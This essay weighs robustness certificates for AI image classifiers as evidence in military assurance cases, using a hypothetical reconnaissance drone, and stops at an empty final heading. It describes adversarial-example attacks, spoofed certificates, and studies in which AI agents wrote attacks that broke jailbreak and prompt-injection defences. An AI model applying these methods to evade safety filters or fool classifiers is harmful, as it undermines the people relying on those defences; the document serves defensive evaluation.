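# Narrow Formal Robustness Guarantees in Military Assurance Cases: Useful Evidence or False Confidence?

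## What a robustness certificate states and how a military assurance case uses evidence

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an AI model's output for one input, such as a photograph, will stay the same if that input is changed in any of a precisely defined set of ways. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system does what it must without unacceptable risk in a defined use. US Defense Department officials have proposed assurance cases as the route to fielding AI systems, and robustness certificates are among the few kinds of evidence about neural networks that come with a proof.

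People disagree about how useful the proof is to a military buyer. Some think it is worth having even if it rules out only one class of attack. Others fear that the word "certified" leads buyers and crews to believe they have more protection than they do. A middle position is to accept the certificate as evidence, but only for a claim no broader than what was proved.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and norms

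An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks. To fool an image classifier, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the score of a wrong class, changes the values slightly in that direction, and repeats until the output changes. People often can't tell the altered image from the original.

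A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can reach and can change. White-box attackers have the model's architecture and parameters. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some attackers can write to the data stream between the camera and the model, while others can only carry out physical attacks, which change objects in the world. Researchers have used physical attacks to mislead face recognition with printed eyeglass frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

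A robustness proof has to specify what the attacker can change, and the field uses perturbation norms to do this. A model receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, holding the amount the attacker adds to each number, and a perturbation norm measures its size. Suppose an attacker changes one number by 0.3 and another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, which is 0.4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.5. The L0 norm is the count of altered numbers, which is 2. Once a norm and a limit r are chosen, the attacker is permitted to produce any image within distance r of the original, and these images form a ball around it.

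*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a typical threat model for certificates. The attacker has full white-box knowledge but can act only by choosing an input, which may be the worst point anywhere in the ball. The attacker does not control the computer that runs the model and cannot predict the random numbers it will draw.

### The guarantee itself

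Zargarbashi and colleagues treat a robustness certificate as a yes-or-no test. If the test returns yes for an image at radius r, the model gives the same output on every image within r of it. The certified radius is the largest r for which the test returns yes.

Passing the test proves that there is no adversarial example inside the ball. Failing it is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the method may have been too weak to prove that none does. Specialists call such a test sound but not complete. The definition also doesn't refer to the true label, so a model that labels a school bus as a tank can pass the test for that picture if it gives the same label under every small change.

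Researchers usually obtain certificates for large image classifiers through randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee in the form researchers still use. Its procedure for one image is as follows.

1. Make noisy copies of the image by adding random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in it.
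2. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate answer, A.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many come back as A.
4. From that count, compute pA, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy comes back as A. Set the bound low enough that the chance of its being too high is at most 0.1%. Take pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other class, to be 1 − pA.
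5. If pA exceeds one half, return A together with the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is just under 2. So with σ = 0.5, pA at least 0.977 and pB at most 0.023, the bracket comes to about 4, and a quarter of 4 is a radius of about 1.0. To support a lower bound of 0.977, about 97,850 of the 100,000 noisy copies have to come back as class A.

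Agreement under random noise can limit the effect of a deliberate change because a small shift to the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, so the new distribution of copies largely overlaps the old one. Some of the agreement on the old distribution must therefore survive on the new one. Cohen and colleagues found that, among all classifiers that fit the count, the one that would lose the most agreement has a plane at right angles to the shift as its boundary between classes. For that worst case, a shift of length d leaves class A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 is one standard deviation of the noise and leaves 84% of the noisy copies in class A. A shift of 1.0 is two standard deviations and leaves 50%, which is no longer a majority.

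The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than r, some classifier fits the same counts but changes its answer, so extending the guarantee beyond r requires knowing more about the network.

The choice of σ affects both the largest radius that can be certified and the accuracy of the classifier. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the statistical lower bound on pA would be only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95, so no image can reach radius 1.0, and *DensePure* (2022) reports a certified share of zero at that radius for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. More noise raises the cap but makes images harder to recognise. *DensePure* also reports that, for a method by Carlini and colleagues, accuracy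 on unaltered images falls from 77.2% at σ = 0.5 to 64.6% at σ = 1.0.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, meaning the whole routine of adding noise and taking the majority answer, and gives no guarantee for the network on its own. If an integrator removes the noise to save power, the certificates no longer apply, regardless of what the contractor's test report contains.

Bound propagation certifies predictions without adding noise, so its certificates involve no sampling error. It takes the range of values each pixel could have under the permitted changes and carries those ranges through the network layer by layer. It issues a certificate if the lowest possible score for the chosen class is still higher than the highest possible score for every other class. However, Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that the method requires changes to training,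 restricts the design of the network and becomes infeasible for complex models.

Smoothing, by contrast, leaves a small chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without sampling error, puts that chance below 0.1% in typical use and argues that even this risk rules out smoothing where security is critical. The objection seems overdone for image classifiers, because if a model mislabels one unaltered image in five, those errors are a larger problem than one false certificate in a thousand.

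A looser use of the word "certificate" is more troublesome. To reduce the computation that smoothing requires, Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a less demanding substitute test whose guarantee holds on average. Over many future inputs, at most a chosen share (5% in their ImageNet experiment) pass the test although an attacker has changed the output. They openly call this guarantee "marginal". It covers a population of images but does not extend to any particular image, class or subgroup. A program office, the military organisation that buys a system and accepts it from the contractor, would need to ask which kind of certificate it is getting.

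### Certified accuracy and empirical attack success

Each certificate covers one image, so researchers summarise the results over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound, because some images without a certificate may also be safe. At least this share of the test images would withstand every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. As *RRISE* (2026) notes, the origin of the change does not matter, so the guarantee covers both sensor noise and enemy action within the radius.

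Empirical attack success is how often the attacks tried in a test changed the model's output. Each success is a real failure of the model, but the figure can overestimate robustness because a stronger attack may still change the output for an image that withstood the attacks in the test.

In a hypothetical test, a classifier correctly labels 770 of 1,000 unaltered images and has certificates at radius 1.0 for 600 of those. A red team, testers who play the enemy, then attacks every image within the same radius, and the classifier still labels 680 correctly. Under the worst possible attack within that radius, it would therefore label between 600 and 680 images correctly. Further work can only narrow this range, either through stronger attacks that lower the upper bound or through better proof techniques that raise the lower one.

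There is reason to distrust the upper figure. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them. Carlini and Wagner, for example, bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The main attraction of the lower figure is that stronger attacks do not reduce it.

The comparison works only if both figures use the same norm and radius, which is not always the case. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, needs a conversion factor, the square root of a number of features, to relate its certified radii to limits on the change in any single feature.

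### A reconnaissance drone

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone has a camera that feeds an image classifier. The classifier sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into classes such as tank, lorry and civilian car, and an operator in the field acts on the labels. The contractor has used randomized smoothing and reports 60% certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1.0, which is large enough for an attacker to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

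The figure is realistic. On ImageNet at this radius, *DensePure* reports 59.8% for the method of Carlini and colleagues and 67.0% for its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 64%, but they used only 100 test images, so sampling error alone could move the result by nine points either way. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019. All these results are for everyday photographs, and results for aerial pictures of camouflaged vehicles could be better or worse.

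The 60% figure describes the contractor's test images, which the drone will never see again. In principle, the drone could certify each frame as it arrives and abstain when the test fails. A certificate of radius 1.0 on the received frame would show that the clean frame gets the same label if it lies within that distance. But certification is slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain prediction from 100 noisy copies. Hardware has improved since, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still describes standard certification as prohibitive on small onboard computers, which cannot process many copies in parallel.

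So the drone most likely flies with no certificate for any frame it sees. Going from "60% of the test images" to "about 60% of the images over the battlefield" is an ordinary statistical inference that the proof does not support, and it fails if the battlefield looks different from the test set.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the terms for placing such a figure in an argument. Kapusta, Jin and their colleagues work at the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life and while it operates within its defined scope. An assurance claim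 is a statement that the relevant people must be sufficiently confident in before the system has that assurance. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that shows such a claim is true.

Every system has the same top-level claim, that it will meet the standard in the definition of assurance. Developers break that claim into sub-claims and attach evidence to each. A system counts as assured once the relevant people have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it.

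Kapusta and colleagues accept evidence from many kinds of assessment, including tests, experiments, analyses, audits, inspections and simulations, so a certificate qualifies. They also note that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how a modern machine learning model will behave when its input changes slightly. A certificate provides such a guarantee near a particular input, which helps to explain its appeal to people who write assurance cases.

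Assurance engineers also use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. Suppose the 60% figure is the evidence for the sub-claim "the drone's classifier withstands adversarial attack". Even if the proof is flawless, an enemy who parks an inflatable tank in a field defeats the claim without altering any numbers in the data stream.

The framework has three phases. Developers first define the claims, the types of evidence and the rules for review. They then assess and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it when something changes. The last phase matters for certificates because the noisy-copy counts came from one fixed set of model parameters. Retraining, which Kapusta and colleagues expect to be common, replaces those parameters, so the contractor has to run the certification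 again.

The framework does treat adversarial inputs as a source of risk and calls for rigorous red-teaming. Its warning about separate offices is relevant here, because each office can pass the system within its own field. Penetration testers may check the software for familiar weaknesses without ever feeding it a perturbed image, while a safety board approves the mechanics and overlooks what an adversarial patch could make the machine do. A certificate could easily become another such result, correct on its own terms but unconnected to the other findings. The framework also sets no level of performance or risk that a system must meet, so the people who read the case must decide whether 60% is enough, and for what purpose.

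### Who reads the case

Four groups matter for the drone. The testers produce much of the evidence and are the most likely to know what σ and a Euclidean radius are. In the air force, the program office writes the master plan for testing, including its thresholds and evaluation criteria, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force. That plan could turn "60% at radius 1.0" from a research result into a condition of acceptance.

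The approving official decides whether the drone may deploy. For high-risk systems such as AI-enabled weapons, the National Academies expect officials at this level to look for expected behaviour, boundary conditions, likely failures and their consequences. A certified radius describes one boundary condition, in units that few officials will have seen before.

Operators care less about tests in controlled settings than about whether the system performs under operational conditions and what could happen if it degrades or fails. Air crews have traditionally relied on test results that come with explicit warnings about the limits of performance. An operator who learns that the classifier is "certified", but not for what radius, gets no such warning.

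All these people need what the National Academies call "justified confidence", which rests on direct evidence from design and operational testing. Its content differs from one level to the next. From the 60% figure, a careful contractor could claim that, for 60% of the test images, no digital change of Euclidean length below 1.0 alters a correct label, with at most a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. A bolder contractor could attach the same test report to a claim that the drone is certified robust against adversarial attack.

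## The case that a narrow guarantee is worth having

Researchers built the first certified defences in response to a long run of defences that stronger attacks had broken. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the reviewers had finished reading them. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" and proposed building defences that hold against every attack within a stated class, even a narrow one. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives the same motive for later work on certificates.

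The case for a narrow guarantee consists of four arguments, and each depends on a premise that could turn out to be false.

- A certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. This helps a military buyer if future enemies will make changes that fall inside the certified set.
- A certificate closes one region of the search, so a red team can spend its effort elsewhere. The saving is real only if that region would have been expensive to search.
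- A certificate forces the attacker towards larger changes. For this to matter, larger changes have to be easier to notice or dearer to make.
- A certificate gives the contractor a robustness figure that a weak test cannot inflate. The program office still has to rule out the other ways of inflating it.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The main evidence for these arguments comes from defences supported only by tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from a single conference. The developers of all nine had argued that they would withstand a white-box attacker, but none had a proof. Seven of the defences worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal that shows an attacker which way to push each pixel. This hid adversarial examples from the usual search without removing them. Athalye and colleagues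 used searches that coped with the missing signal, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Accuracy under attack, measured for each defence on its own, fell to 9% or lower in six cases, including four where it fell to zero.

The remaining two defences relied on adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images. One still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its developers' claims. So a defence without a certificate can be sound, but it is difficult for a buyer to tell which ones are.

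One remedy was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all researchers proposing new defences did this by 2020, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. The original evaluators had commonly reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, and most of the defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of the failure rate across the field, but they did report on every defence they chose.

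In both studies, the attackers kept to the norm and limit used in the paper that proposed each defence. The narrow claims in those papers were wrong despite having been tested. A valid certificate for the same claim would have ruled out that error.

Much the same happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. The rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96%. PIGuard, a detector, did somewhat better, at 71%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than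 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario. They conclude that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust".

A norm-based certificate would not have helped these twelve, because an attacker who can write any text isn't limited to small changes. The study is evidence about how far to trust tests, and only indirectly about certificates.

### When AI agents write the attacks

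AI agents can now carry out some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 could not be automated because each needs careful tuning to its target. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the code of 75 image defences, 51 from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course. An agent broke a defence if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half. In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real ones, and a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. In the version published that July, they reported 30% for a newer model and 37% for several agents combined.

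Some defences may have survived because the agents attacking them wrote bad code. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the sixteen defences written for an obsolete version of one software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't contain.

Those agents implemented known kinds of attack. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that write new attack algorithms, starting from a library of 33 existing methods. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of the test queries, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against the large version of Meta SecAlign, the success rates were 100% and 82%, although the agents had developed their algorithms on unrelated models. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published ideas. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, have to survive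 such attacks.

When attacks are easy to develop, test results go out of date sooner. A program office that accepts the reconnaissance drone based on this year's red-team report may face an enemy with next year's agents. The model's certificates will remain as valid as they are now as long as its parameters don't change. They also hold against a white-box attacker, which matters because the drone could crash behind enemy lines and the enemy could recover the model.

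On the other hand, the program office can run the same agents before it signs, so its test figures should become lower and more accurate. In the hypothetical test, 680 of 1,000 images withstood the red team, and 600 of those had certificates. Better attacks might reduce the 680 to 610. The certificates would then add less to what the testers know, but without them nobody could tell that 610 was close to the guaranteed minimum of 600.

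Agents also attack in ways that no norm describes. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attack and repair the software of a self-driving vehicle and a humanoid robot over eight generations. The repairs got the machines working again in particular cases but did not establish lasting robustness. Automation therefore increases both the value of a certificate against changes inside its set and the danger from everything outside that set.

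### What a red team saves

In the hypothetical test, the red team could skip small-change attacks on the 600 certified images and concentrate on the other 400, or on paint, decoys and the data link.

The saving depends on how much machine time and expert time the skipped work would have taken. Nasr and colleagues observe that algorithms needing little computation are far better than people at finding small changes that fool image classifiers. Against language models, people still did better in 2025. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Devising a decoy or a paint scheme probably takes the same kind of inventiveness as attacking a language model. If so, a certificate mostly saves machine time and frees few of the people a red team is short of. It saves more when the defence is new and unusual, because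 an expert may otherwise spend days working out how to attack it properly.

The enemy can save effort in the same way. An attacker who knows the certified radius around an image can skip searching inside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) presents an attack that uses this information to take larger steps. The attack produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That is reasonable but would not help for long after the enemy captured a drone, since anyone who has the smoothed classifier can compute the radii.

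### How much larger the attack has to be

Cullen and colleagues criticize certificates, but they describe the size of the certified ball as a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack would be and how much effort it would take. Elsewhere in the same paper, they withdraw the claim about effort because attackers can exploit the certificates.

At the radii that researchers now achieve, the effect on visibility is slight. The drone's certified radius of 1.0 covers changes of 8 steps to only about 1,000 of an image's 150,528 numbers. *AutoAdvExBench* follows the usual convention for ImageNet and lets the attacker change every number by 8 steps. On an image of the drone's size, such a change has a Euclidean length of up to

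√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12

which is twelve times the certified radius. Athalye and colleagues treat two images that differ by this little per pixel as visually identical. An attacker could therefore go far beyond the certificate before anyone noticed.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that the radii certified by smoothing in general are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Smoothing can certify larger radii, but only for a minority of images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet test images at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

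The size of a change in pixel values is also a poor guide to whether people will notice it. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes, so that the altered picture lies well outside the certified ball of the original. The classifier mislabels the altered picture and issues a certificate with a large radius for the wrong label. Despite the paper's title, the proof still holds, because it never covered whether the label was right.

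Even an obvious change helps the defender only if someone sees it, and nobody will if the drone sends its operator labels but no images.

### Why testing badly does not help the contractor

A contractor who measures robustness by attacking the system has a reason to attack weakly, because every failed attack improves the figure. The amount of effort can make a large difference. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set AI attackers on AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% of the time over fifteen rounds, and a contractor could honestly report either result.

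Stricter tests must also have limits. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tailors its attacks to each defence because earlier tests of such defences were limited in scope, but it allows the attacker at most ten rounds of queries.

Reviewers can look for signs of an inflated result. Athalye and colleagues listed five, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, which should be impossible if the white-box attack is working properly. A clean result on all five doesn't prove that a defence is genuine, although other researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences pass all five checks even though they merely hide the gradient.

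The best of the four arguments seems to be that a certificate gives contractors an incentive to do careful work. A loose proof makes a system look less robust than it is, while careless attack testing has the opposite effect. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause more than 35% error. Wong and Kolter lowered the bound to 5.8% for the same size of change, using a different method and a larger network. A contractor who wants a better number has to build a more robust model or find a tighter proof, and the buyer gains from both.

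A contractor can still cheat. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that ignores its input can be certified everywhere. Suppose a classifier returns "no target" for 75% of noisy copies, whatever the image shows. The smoothing formula gives it a radius of about 0.67σ. Since noise doesn't affect this classifier, the contractor can set σ to 10 and report a radius of 6.7 for every image. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so it prevents the contractor from taking credit for every image. But if 90% of the test images contain no target, the same classifier has 90% certified accuracy. The program office therefore needs to choose the test images itself, and to fix the norm and the radius before the contractor starts work.

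### If the attacker steps outside the set

One objection is that a competent enemy will attack outside the conditions the proof covers, which they can do by using a sticker, rotating the object or changing more pixels. Athalye and colleagues note that it is often easy to find imperceptible adversarial examples by going beyond a defence's stated limits.

This reply most weakens the argument about larger changes, which holds only if attacks outside the certified set are harder to carry out or easier to spot. At a radius of 1.0, most of them are neither. The argument could hold if researchers certified robustness to much larger changes, or to sets of changes that match what people notice.

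The argument about future attacks still holds, but its value to an air force depends on how many of those attacks will fall inside the set. If the enemy never gets access to the data stream, that number could be close to zero. The guarantee saves the red team effort whatever the enemy does, as long as the testers would otherwise have searched the region, but the saving is modest for the reasons already given.

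The argument about inflated figures still holds, because it concerns the contractor's conduct, not the enemy's. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues re-examined published defences and found that twenty failed, wholly or partly, within the attack limits stated in the defences' own papers. A program office that had bought any of these twenty because of the published tests would have been misled about the narrow claim itself, even if no enemy ever tried an attack outside those limits, such as a sticker.

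Cullen and colleagues concede that any improvement from a certificate makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. But they worry that people who believe they have a guarantee will neglect other defences.

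## The case that certificates create false confidence

The fullest statement of this worry is *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a position paper that Cullen and three colleagues presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Cullen and two of the colleagues work at the University of Melbourne. The third, Paul Montague, works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, which also funded the research, so some of the criticism comes from inside a defence department.

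These critics argue that people take a certificate to mean more than it does, though they don't dispute the proofs. They conclude that today's guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security", where security theater means protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

### Distance to the nearest change of class

Papers on certified defences usually describe the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes the image is clean and the model has labelled it correctly, but a classifier in the field can't check either condition. According to Cullen and colleagues, the proof bounds only the distance to the nearest image that the model would classify differently.

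Suppose the reconnaissance drone receives a frame, labels it "lorry" and computes a radius of 0.8. If the frame is a clean picture of a lorry, no attack smaller than 0.8 can change the label. But the frame may show a tank, and an attacker may already have altered it. In that case, the certificate guarantees that no change smaller than 0.8 will restore the correct label. The operator sees the same label and radius either way. The paper's first theorem is that a certificate of a given size can belong to a right class or a wrong one, so the operator can't tell from the certificate whether anyone has attacked the input.

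One example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, so it has a certified radius of 0.67σ on every image. At σ = 0.5, a drone with this classifier would report "no target, certified radius 0.34" for an empty desert, a column of tanks and a covered lens. These certificates are all valid, and they even understate the classifier's robustness, since no change to the image would alter the answer. But they are useless because they contain no information about accuracy.

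The theorem matters less in an acceptance test, where the testers know the true labels. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual description holds when someone knows the true class. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification partly by arguing that it means different things at different stages of building and using a model, and can provide a formal guarantee at each. The theorem applies mainly to a system that certifies the inputs it receives and lets someone rely on the result. A drone too slow to certify frames in flight can't mislead its operator in this way, although faster certification would remove that accidental protection.

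### When the attacker's change is smaller than the radius

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe certifying the received input as the standard use of a certificate, and their reasoning shows that it can be informative. An attacker takes a clean frame and moves it some distance d. Distance is the same in both directions, so the clean frame also lies d away from the frame that the drone receives. If the received frame has a certified radius larger than d, the clean frame is inside the certified ball, where every image gets the same label. The attacker has altered the frame without altering the answer. (Some changes aren't symmetric. If the attacker inserts words into a text, the defender needs a certificate against deletions.)

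In the hypothetical test described earlier, the classifier labelled 770 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Suppose an attacker can move each image by up to 1.0, and the operator trusts only labels certified at that radius. If we ignore the small sampling error, any certified wrong label must be one the model would also have given the clean image, so there can be at most 230 of them under any attack. An operator who trusted every label could face between 320 and 400 failures under the worst attack. The attacker can still prevent certification, which leaves the cautious operator with fewer labels to trust but adds no new certified errors.

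The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A certificate can't show whether someone tampered with the frame. But an operator mostly needs to know whether tampering changed the label, and a certificate can establish that if the attacker is limited. Cullen and colleagues concede that the predicted class stays constant in this case, but add that it may still be wrong. That is an accuracy problem, which ordinary testing can measure.

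Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, applied the same reasoning to adversarial patches, where the attacker can repaint one square of the image at will but nothing outside it. Their defence covers several parts of the received image in turn and checks whether the labels agree. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of each image. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the attack fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE, the best earlier defence of the masking type, did so for none, and Zhou and colleagues proved that defences of its kind can't certify a successfully attacked version of an image they had certified when clean.

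These certificates give the user useful information about images that really were under attack, but they depend on the assumption that every input is either clean or carries a single patch of the permitted size. Zhou and colleagues also warn that if a model mislabels the clean image, an attacker can produce an altered version that carries a certificate for the wrong label. They make this criticism of a rival method based on smoothing, which labels 71.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.

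### When the attacker goes further

A certificate on a received frame shows only that either the model would give the clean frame the same label or someone has changed the frame by more than the certified radius. If the operator doesn't know how much an attacker can change a frame, they can't tell from the certificate which of these is true.

In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and two colleagues presented the first attack to exploit this weakness. It searches for smooth changes in shading that make the classifier assign a picture's noisy copies to the same wrong class. They called the resulting certificates "spoofed", although they were genuine outputs of the certification method.

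The size of the radius did not reliably indicate an attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the average radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it was 0.61 for natural images and 0.38 for attacked ones. Cullen and colleagues mention that attacked images might have smaller radii because they tend to lie near a class boundary, but call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The ImageNet figures fit the heuristic, but the CIFAR-10 figures contradict it. Even the ImageNet result may make the defence look better than it is, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation.

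They also attacked networks certified by bound propagation. On nine small networks certified against changes of up to 8 steps in each color value, about 33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of natural images received the right label with one.

A natural objection in 2020 was that such large changes might be visible. Vo, Haq and colleagues set out to make them smaller in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, a 2026 conference paper. Montague and another scientist from the Defence Science and Technology Group are among the co-authors, so this study and the position paper aren't wholly independent. The attack changes only the parts of a picture that most affect the label, and follows the natural outlines of objects. For each model and noise level, Vo and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images that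 the model had labelled correctly and certified, and allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Against an ensemble of three networks with smoothing at σ = 0.25, the attack produced a wrong label almost every time, while the 2020 method levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong class, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time and the 2020 method just over 20%. Against DensePure, the strongest of the three defences tested, the attack succeeded in 30% to 100% of cases, depending on how much the attacker could change the image. The wrong labels often had certified radii close to or above those of the original images, although the ensemble gave them smaller radii at the highest noise level.

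These results are consistent with the reasoning about limited attackers. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, no certificate can exceed a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The smallest allowance in the study, 2, exceeds both limits, so an attacker who used all of it would be outside any certificate possible for those models. The largest allowance, 10, is below the length of about 12 that researchers conventionally treat as hard to see on an image of this size.

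The evidence that people would miss the changes is weaker. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of attacked images, one made by the new method and one by another, and the workers picked the new method's image as more natural in 58% to 74% of cases. This compares the two attacks but doesn't measure how often someone would notice that an image had been altered.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a certificate scheme can currently offer is the absence of a certificate. This seems to overstate how informative a missing certificate is. Certification may fail only because the proof method was weak, and an attacker can make it fail on purpose. When Vo and colleagues tested a single network at σ = 0.5, 84% of the attempts to force a particular class with the smallest allowance made the classifier abstain. An operator would then know not to trust the frame, which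 is useful, but the abstention might be enough for an enemy who wanted to hide a tank.

### When the true answer changes inside the ball

The reply about limited attackers depends on the assumption that a small change to a picture doesn't change what it shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on handwritten digits. They took a model with 87% certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, and altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The model mostly kept its original answer, as certified. It agreed with human readers on 63% of 100 digits that a program altered, and on 12% of 50 that one of the researchers altered by hand.

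A change of 0.4 per pixel is very large, and the drone's radius of 1.0 is very small by comparison. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues needed a change of length 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple and one of length 22 to replace a hermit crab with a strawberry. But they point out that small objects are an exception, because a short perturbation can cover one up.

Small objects are what a reconnaissance drone looks for. A distant vehicle might fill 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 numbers. If it differs from the ground behind it by 29 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, adding it to the picture is a change of length

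√75 × 29/255 ≈ 0.98

which is inside the certified ball. A certificate of radius 1.0 for "no target" on an empty field therefore guarantees that the classifier will also return "no target" when that vehicle drives into view. No attacker is involved. A larger radius would make this worse, so a program office that simply asks for the largest radius on offer could be asking for a classifier that overlooks faint targets.

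### Certificates as information for attackers

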